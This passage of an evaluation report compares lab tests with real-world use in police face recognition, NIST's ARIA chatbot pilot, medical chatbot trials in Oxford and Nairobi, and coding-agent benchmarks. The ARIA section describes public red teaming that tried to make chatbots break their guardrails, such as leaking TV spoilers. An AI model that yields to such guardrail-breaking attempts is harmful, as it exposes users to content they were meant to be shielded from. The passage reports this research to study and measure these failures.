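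Campaigners object to the identity checks themselves as well as to the error rates. In June, when BTP had scanned 330,000 faces, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) called the figures "laughable" and said that innocent people should not have to undergo identity checks on their way through a station. A lower false alert rate does not answer this objection, which concerns everyone the cameras scan. In a poll of Londoners that Jaffer reports, commissioned by a face verification company, 70% supported some police use of the technology, but two thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people.

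### Errors after the match

A correct search can still lead to a wrongful arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made several such arrests. It blames officers for treating candidates from a face search as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States, instead of as leads to investigate.

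The laboratory's figures for the British database show why this is dangerous. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches with good photographs and no threshold, and half of the suspects are in the database. The software will put the right person first in about 99.9% of the searches for those 500 suspects. In the other 500 searches it will put the wrong person first, so about half of the people at the top of the lists are innocent. If detectives used a threshold of 0.70 and their searches followed the mix of police arrests, the 500 searches for absent suspects would still return about 65 wrong people.

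The people a search returns will often look convincingly like the suspect, because the software searched the whole database for the closest faces. An officer or witness who then notices the likeness adds little independent evidence. Officers need something else, such as a phone record or an alibi that fails. In evidence to the UK Parliament, face recognition researchers explained that people make the final identification by choosing from the candidate list.

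The British government relied on those people in its response to the test of the Police National Database software. Its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias the laboratory found. The laboratory did not test whether they do, because it left officers' decisions out of its evaluation. The mistaken stops in the early London trials give some reason to doubt that the protection works.

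The government therefore asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine the matter with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. The government expected the inspection to start before the end of March 2026. To test the police's claim, inspectors would have to follow individual searches from the submitted picture to the arrest and find out what other evidence officers had before they acted.

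## NIST's three-level pilot test of chatbots

The results of a chatbot, like those of a police face search, depend on both the software and the people who use it. In autumn 2024 NIST studied both in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications, each a text chatbot built on a large language model.

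The pilot, ARIA 0.1, had three levels. In model testing, NIST sent an application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, members of the public tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, recruited people used it for everyday tasks. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) wanted to trace the same task through all three levels to learn how an application's abilities relate to its risks and its effects on people.

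Mark Przybocki, who co-wrote the 2000 guide that sorted biometric tests into three kinds, is now chief of NIST's Information Access Division and has spoken publicly for ARIA. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes him as saying that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. ARIA's three levels resemble the three kinds of biometric test but may have a separate origin. In its FAQ on the programme, NIST (2024) mentions biometrics only as one of several fields in which it has run evaluations for decades.

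### Harmless tasks in place of serious risks

NIST did not ask the public to extract weapons recipes or private data from chatbots. It chose three harmless tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

| Task | What the application should do | Risk it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous or private information |
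| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to a person's diet, allergies and preferences | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | False statements made with confidence |

Schwartz and colleagues argue that such a substitute removes the dangerous content but keeps the ways people look for it. Someone who wants a secret, whether the end of a TV series or how to grow a pathogen, may ask directly, then indirectly, then piece it together from the answers to harmless questions. Testers can also reuse harmless tasks for years.

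How far a result carries over to the risk it represents depends on the task. Pathfinder is close to its risk, because an invented ferry service is itself a false statement made with confidence. TV Spoilers is much further from its risk, because developers commonly train their models to refuse requests about weapons, whereas participants had to build spoiler protection for this test. An application may therefore leak the end of a series but refuse to help with a pathogen, or the reverse. Testers would have to run both kinds of test on the same models to find out whether those that leak more spoilers also leak more dangerous information.

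### What happened at each level

The pilot report by NIST (2025) lists only 16 prompts for model testing. The three for TV Spoilers were about the series *Friends*, the eight for Meal Planner were requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, and the five for Pathfinder were about a trip to Baltimore. Schwartz and colleagues assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly, so they intended this level only to confirm that each application worked as claimed.

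The red teaming was larger, with 457 people enrolling in September and October 2024 to attack three models. They might, for example, try to get a model to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit Humane Intelligence opened the exercise to any adult living in the United States.

NIST used "guardrail" to mean a rule about what an application may reveal and must withhold. An application broke the guardrail if it revealed a spoiler or if it held back permitted information, such as what other shows an actor had been in. Counting both failures is sensible, and similar to reporting false matches and false non-matches together, because otherwise an application could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

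Field testers started with a session on any topic, then looked up a TV series, planned a meal and planned a trip of their own choosing. They could send as many messages as they liked. Afterwards they rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was. They also said whether they had seen a spoiler, a forbidden ingredient or a false travel fact, and how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip.

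Such testers are good judges of whether an answer was useful to them, but they may miss errors. Someone who has not seen the last season of a series may not recognise a spoiler, and someone who has never been to Baltimore may believe that a made-up museum there is real. NIST therefore also had seven annotators read and label 508 dialogues from the three levels, which produced 1,582 annotations.

### How labels became a risk score

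NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation. The score runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. For the meal planner, it works as follows:

1. NIST converts each answer to the 0–10 scale. A tester who gives the application the top mark for helpfulness adds a 0 for unhelpfulness.
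2. It summarises all the answers to each question. In field testing, for example, the annotators' question about out-of-date information came to 5.12.
3. It combines the questions into one score from the annotators (3.56 in field testing) and one from the testers (2.03). It takes the mean for the annotators and the median for the field testers.
4. It averages those two scores to get 2.80 for field testing. Model testing has no human testers, so its score comes from the annotators alone.
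5. It takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score. For the meal planner that is 6.30, from model testing.

Using the highest of the three level scores as the overall score prevents a developer from offsetting a bad result at one level with good results at the others. But the overall score can then depend entirely on the level with the least data. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a level with eight prompts, while the average of its three level scores is 4.16.

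This method improves on a plain score because NIST publishes every intermediate figure, so readers can check what makes up a high score. Greenberg and colleagues call the result a measurement tree because each figure branches into the ones below it.

### The three published examples

Greenberg and colleagues published results for three applications, each with a different model and task. The data came from 196 sessions, with questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

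| Level | Travel planner | Spoiler application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

If these scores are right, model testing predicted field testing results poorly, and its errors went in both directions. The meal planner looked risky on fixed prompts and much safer with people, while the spoiler application looked safer on fixed prompts. A developer could not correct for this by adding the same margin to every model-testing score.

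However, the levels did not measure the same things. Annotators answered five questions at every level: whether the application failed to work as claimed, missed the point of the request, broke a guardrail, gave out-of-date information or left the user dissatisfied. Field testing added further questions for the annotators as well as the testers' own ratings. The gap can be recalculated from the published figures with only the shared questions, or with only the one about guardrails:

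| What the score includes | Spoilers, model testing | Spoilers, field testing | Meals, model testing | Meals, field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything NIST counted | 2.29 | 4.29 | 6.30 | 2.80 |
| The five shared questions | 2.29 | 2.88 | 6.30 | 2.84 |
| Broken guardrails only | 5.00 | 3.26 | 5.33 | 2.50 |

For the spoiler application, most of the gap disappears when the questions are the same. On guardrails alone the gap reverses, and the application did better with people than on the fixed prompts. The field testers gave it the best possible score on whether it had revealed spoilers. Its overall score was raised by their ratings for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, which were 5.00, the middle of the scale. The application's main weakness was apparently mediocre discussion of television, which is much less serious than leaking secrets.

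NIST's use of the median to summarise ratings also affected the result. Three of the testers' five scores for this application were 5.00 and the other two were 1.67 and 0, so the median was 5.00 but the mean was 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46 and make red teaming the application's worst level.

The meal planner's gap is more robust because it is about as large on the shared questions. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The shared questions make the first explanation less likely, because annotators judged the dialogues at both levels and still scored field testing much lower. They gave the application 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing on whether it failed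 to work as claimed.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Several begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense unless the application remembers an earlier message. Another asks for the food to be "the more raw, the better". An application could fail on these prompts and still help most people plan dinner. The result could also be bad luck, since there were only eight prompts, all about one meal.

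The annotators' labels add further uncertainty. NIST reports that before calibration, annotators asked whether an application had broken a guardrail answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Calibration normally means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. The calibrated set has 49 "yes" answers and 218 "no" answers. Leaving out the undecided cases, the share of "yes" answers fell from 29% to 18%. The calibrated set is smaller, so a different mix of dialogues may explain some of the fall.

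For one question, annotators rated how much low-value information each application gave, and their ratings seem not to have distinguished between the three. The applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all scored 4.69 in red teaming. Three models doing different tasks are unlikely to be so similar, so the ratings may reflect how the annotators used the scale, or how NIST processed their answers, more than what the applications did. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations in total.

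Greenberg and colleagues warn that the scores do not yet include uncertainty estimates, and do not rank the models by them. The small number of testers would be enough on its own to rule out strong claims about safety. At most 19 field testers used the meal planner. Even if none of them had received a recipe with a dangerous ingredient, the true rate could still be as high as about 16% by the rule of 3.

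### Which kinds of test these were

Field testing in ARIA was a scenario test under the biometric definitions, because NIST recruited the testers, gave them tasks and had them use the applications in its own test environment. Schwartz and colleagues describe the setting as "quasi-real world conditions", and *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) calls it "controlled real-world conditions". The testers chose their own series, meals and trips, which made their requests more realistic than scripted ones. But the questionnaire recorded only whether they intended to cook the meal, not whether anyone cooked it or whether someone with an allergy became ill.

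Model testing was closest to a technology test, because NIST could send the same prompts to every application and repeat them later. But NIST tested complete applications, including any guardrails the developer had added, so a failure could come from the model or from the software around it. NIST also had no answer key, because most of the prompts had no single right answer. Annotators had to judge each response, so the scores depend on their judgement as well as on the application.

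Red teaming has no clear place in the division into technology, scenario and operational tests, since the early biometric guidance left out deliberate attacks. The pilot's red teaming resembled a scenario test because recruited people interacted with a complete system. But the number of successful attacks depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. Kennedy and colleagues describe a later exercise at a security conference, whose organisers chose attackers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot. A higher success rate in that exercise might mean only that the attackers were better.

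None of the three levels was operational. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed to test for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes". NIST could have run an operational test of a meal planner only by studying one that a company already offered, such as a supermarket's, with that company's customers, filters and recipes. ARIA can therefore show that fixed prompts and staged use give different results, but not whether staged use predicts live use.

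### Proposals for tying a test to a place of use

NIST has since turned to helping other organisations design their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's goals and illustrates it with an example. NIST took comments on the draft until October 2026. In September it also published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which Przybocki co-wrote.

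Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that an organisation should decide what matters in its own setting before it picks any test. In context specification, a team interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it, and reads the organisation's policies and records. It then turns their concerns into things that somebody could observe. The team records these, along with what it does not yet know, in a short document called a Context Brief.

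The brief's example is a railway company with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to rank applicants for the job of operations controller. Staff worry that recruiters will rely too heavily on the tool. According to the brief, recruiters have many applications and little time, so they could get used to trusting whoever is at the top of the list. The brief also lists what the company would need to find out, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

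This would help a company choose between the kinds of test. It could use stored applications to check whether the tool ranks qualified candidates highly, but it would have to watch recruiters at work to find out whether they overrule bad rankings. It would also have to decide in advance what would count as success, which the early police trials largely failed to do.

Context specification is still untested. Holmes and colleagues say that the railway company is hypothetical and leave applying the method to real deployments for future work. They also acknowledge that the method depends on accurate internal documents and skilled interviewers, which many organisations lack. A Context Brief does not set the final measures or run the test, so a company that writes a good one still has to test its system to learn how it performs.

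*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, by researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, covers the next step, writing the situations in which to test a system. Financial-sector experts supplied six uses of AI, including drafting reports of suspicious transactions, writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. A language model expanded these into 107 detailed scenarios in three stages. People reviewed the titles and descriptions first, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally the full narrative and the purpose of the test.

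The researchers have used this process only to produce scenarios for future evaluations. They have not yet shown that the results predict how a bank's system will perform. Realistic scenarios alone would not be enough to predict this, because the failure rate also depends on how often each situation comes up. If a call-centre assistant fails in five of 50 scenarios, its failure rate in use could be far above or below 10%. A bank would need its own call records to weight the scenarios by frequency.

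The most practical of the proposals, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), points out that the same model weakness has different consequences in different products. A general chatbot may invent a historical fact, a customer-service bot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system may pay the wrong refund. Testers should therefore access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, but isolate it so that the test cannot pay out real money.

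The guidance also suggests how to decide whether a system has passed when no general standard exists. Testers can list failures that they will not accept even once, and compare the remaining results with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. If an unacceptable failure occurs, the developer should fix it and the testers should repeat the test until it no longer occurs. As in biometrics, the repeat test should use new cases, because otherwise the developer may fix only the responses to the prompts that failed.

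Parts of this approach have been tried. Singapore AISI cites an agent-testing exercise it ran jointly with its Korean counterpart, and a Global AI Assurance Pilot that applied similar principles to real products. The institute acknowledges that results are hard to compare between deployments because each test is tailored to one system. Wayman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about biometric tests.

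Nearly all of the guidance concerns scenario testing, in a copy of the real system. It calls monitoring after release essential because a system's behaviour may shift as its users, connected software and surroundings change. It also recommends that developers keep their earlier tests so they can rerun them. This would show whether the system still handles the old cases, but finding failures that the tests don't cover would require examining what real users ask and what happens to them afterwards.

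## Medical advice from chatbots: exams, volunteers and clinics

NIST's chatbot pilot did not include live use. In medicine, researchers have tested similar AI systems on stored questions, with recruited volunteers and in working clinics.

Frontier models now outscore doctors on stored questions. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations that 262 doctors helped to write, and a language model marks the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) scored 32.0% and o3 (2025) scored 59.8%. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) then built HealthBench Professional, a harder set of clinical tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4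 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the product added 10.9 points, more than twice the model's 4.4-point lead over the doctors. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. OpenAI wrote both benchmarks, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* warns that frontier models also train on public data that includes medical exams.

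### The Oxford trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps people who are not doctors. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described symptoms that the participant was to imagine having at home. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

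The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group provided 600 responses, in which participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to it. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and to simulated patients, copies of GPT-4o that consulted the chatbots in place of people.

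| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Under about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The chatbots gave people no advantage over a search engine. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The 48% in the table is calculated from that ratio.

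The scoring may exaggerate the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have had a better chance of a match. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models each had to give exactly one answer. On that measure the gap was about 12 percentage points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

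### Where the advice was lost

Accuracy fell during the conversations and again afterwards. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. People then named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their answers, so they must have left it out after at least about half of the conversations in which the chatbot had mentioned one.

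To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of these, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

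The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, while the other advised lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two cases the chatbot started with a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details.

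People were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some people had little basis for choosing except the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

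Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This is fair, but the users weren't necessarily at fault, because patients often don't know which symptoms to mention. A doctor asks about the ones that matter, and a chatbot could do the same. The transcripts are too few to show how common each problem is. If 16 of 30 first messages were incomplete, the true share could be from about 35% to 70%.

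Under the biometric definitions, this was a scenario test, with the usual weakness that the participants were playing a part. They read about their symptoms instead of feeling them, and they were not frightened. Real patients might describe their pain more fully, or they might panic and leave out more.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Bean and colleagues also checked whether testing the models without users would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the performance of people using that model. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30, it was also higher than their score for choosing the right action. In several cases a model scored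 over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they couldn't be used to predict which scenarios would go badly.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. With only six exam questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, one lucky answer could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. Three models are also too few to show whether models with higher exam scores help their users more.

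The simulated patients were no better a guide to how real users would do. They chose the right action as often as the models alone, so a developer who tested only with them would have seen no drop in performance. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about two or three points better. There was no such relationship for naming conditions.

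The instructions to the simulated patients may explain part of this. The model was told to use simple language and not to invent symptoms, but it was not told to forget any, as many real people did. Better instructions might produce more realistic patients, but the developer would first need transcripts of real people to know what to imitate. Developers still use simulated patients for this kind of product. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, for example, describes validating a symptom-guidance tool on simulated encounters.

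### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o was more useful in a different role. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

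*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other officers, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

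This was an operational test with a control group, which the early police trials lacked. To judge the officers' decisions, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. They scored history-taking, tests ordered, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how many fewer errors the officers with AI Consult made.

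| Type of error | First month | Main period, from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (not significant) | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (not significant) | 12.7% fewer |

In the main period, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

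The main weakness is that the doctors saw only the written record. AI Consult led officers to write longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would mostly hide a real difference between the groups, but if the doctors tended to give longer notes better marks, that could create a false one.

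The study was also not independent. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten worked for Penda.

### How interface and training changed the result

An earlier version of AI Consult had a much weaker interface. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how officers had to press a button and choose one of several prompts. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically. Penda added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming. It also moved the checks earlier, because officers found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

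Some problems appeared only in live use. In the first month, Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the tool was often too slow to help. Tests before release had not revealed the delay because it grew with the number of simultaneous requests. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response below three seconds.

An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit during that month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. A test of the model's advice would have counted this case as a success. But red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

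At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then appointed an experienced user in each clinic to help colleagues, coached officers individually and told them how their record compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with much of the larger effect in the main period. However, Penda was also fixing the software around the same time, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from faster responses and how much from coaching.

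### Whether patients recovered

Fewer errors did not measurably improve patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines did so less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

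The next study of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had fewer patients but followed up nearly all of them. It was a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 officers and 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. No author listed an OpenAI affiliation, but three worked for Penda.

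The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group.

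The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. By the reasoning behind the rule of 30, chance alone could shift each group's count of about 100 failures by about 16%. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that range would mean between 5,200 fewer failures and 400 more. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

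The trial did confirm that AI Consult improved the officers' records. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed only 19.5% of these alerts and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Like the participants in Oxford, the officers often failed to act on good advice, though the trial gave them no added incentive to follow it.

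Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with what looked like a cold. The officer saw a yellow alert to check the boy's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home and might well have seemed fine for the next two weeks.

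### Tests of newer models

The models that patients use have improved since GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, does about as well on OpenAI's health evaluations as the company's best models at the time. But much of the newer evidence still comes from written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

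That figure may also be a poor forecast of live use. In a partial replication on newer general models, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts, like those in the original test, with messages written as a patient might write them, and concluded that the format affected the measured failures. A written test can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well a medical AI system would do with patients. Format does not explain every error, though. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

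Google has tried a chatbot with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of 3, up to about 3% of such conversations could still need to be stopped. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved care.

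### Users, product or kind of test

The Oxford and Nairobi studies both used GPT-4o, so the model's benchmark score cannot explain their different results. The studies also differed in their users, products, tasks, measures of success and kind of test. Two other findings help to separate the effect of the users from that of the product. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues, who found that patients made better choices about where to seek care after using a purpose-built symptom checker.

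| Users | General-purpose language model | Tool built for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | No better than their usual sources (Oxford) | More appropriate decisions about care (Cotte and colleagues) |
| Clinicians | Marginally better diagnoses (earlier study) | Fewer errors in the records (Nairobi) |

In this table, the tools built for the task did better with both kinds of user, which suggests that product design matters more than the user's medical training. A symptom checker can ask for the details that the Oxford participants left out, and AI Consult reads the notes without waiting for a question. The change from the first version of AI Consult to the second also supports this. But the four results come from different studies with different tasks and measures, so they are only suggestive.

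These studies provide the least evidence about how the kind of test affects results, because none measured the same product in the same way in both a staged trial and live use. We can't tell from them whether the Oxford participants would have done better with real symptoms, or whether AI Consult would have looked equally good in a mock clinic. The Oxford trial does separate the effect of the users from that of the model, because the scenarios and models stayed the same while the users changed. Agweyu and colleagues' trial separates the quality of the officers' records from the health of their patients. Researchers could separate the effects of product design and users' training by randomly giving patients with the same complaint either a plain chatbot or one that interviews them first, then doing the same with clinicians.

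## Coding agents: passing tests, getting code accepted and saving time

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a project's files, editing its code and running programs. Companies buy coding agents to get code their engineers can use, in less time than the engineers would need alone. Coding benchmarks mostly measure whether the code passes automatic tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has also studied whether people would accept such code and whether AI saves developers time. These studies concern usefulness, but measuring the safety of a deployed system involves the same problems of method.

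### How SWE-bench Verified marks an answer

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as an issue, such as a bug report, that a person later fixed. Testers give the agent the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The agent edits the files and submits its changes as a patch.

A program then runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

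SWE-bench is a technology test in which every agent gets the same stored problems. It grades patches by running tests, but a patch can pass them all and still be hard to read or break something that no test covers. The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a valid solution that works differently. People screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified for such tests, but OpenAI still found flaws in it.

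### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench problems, as if deciding whether to merge them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) According to METR's counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, mainly to check whether the tests were rejecting good code.

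The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, without being told who had written any patch. They accepted only 68% of the human ones, so some rejections must reflect changed standards or differences of opinion. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. These two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

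| Standard | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic tests | About 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted for the human rate | About 33% |
| Accepted by maintainers, unadjusted | About 23% |

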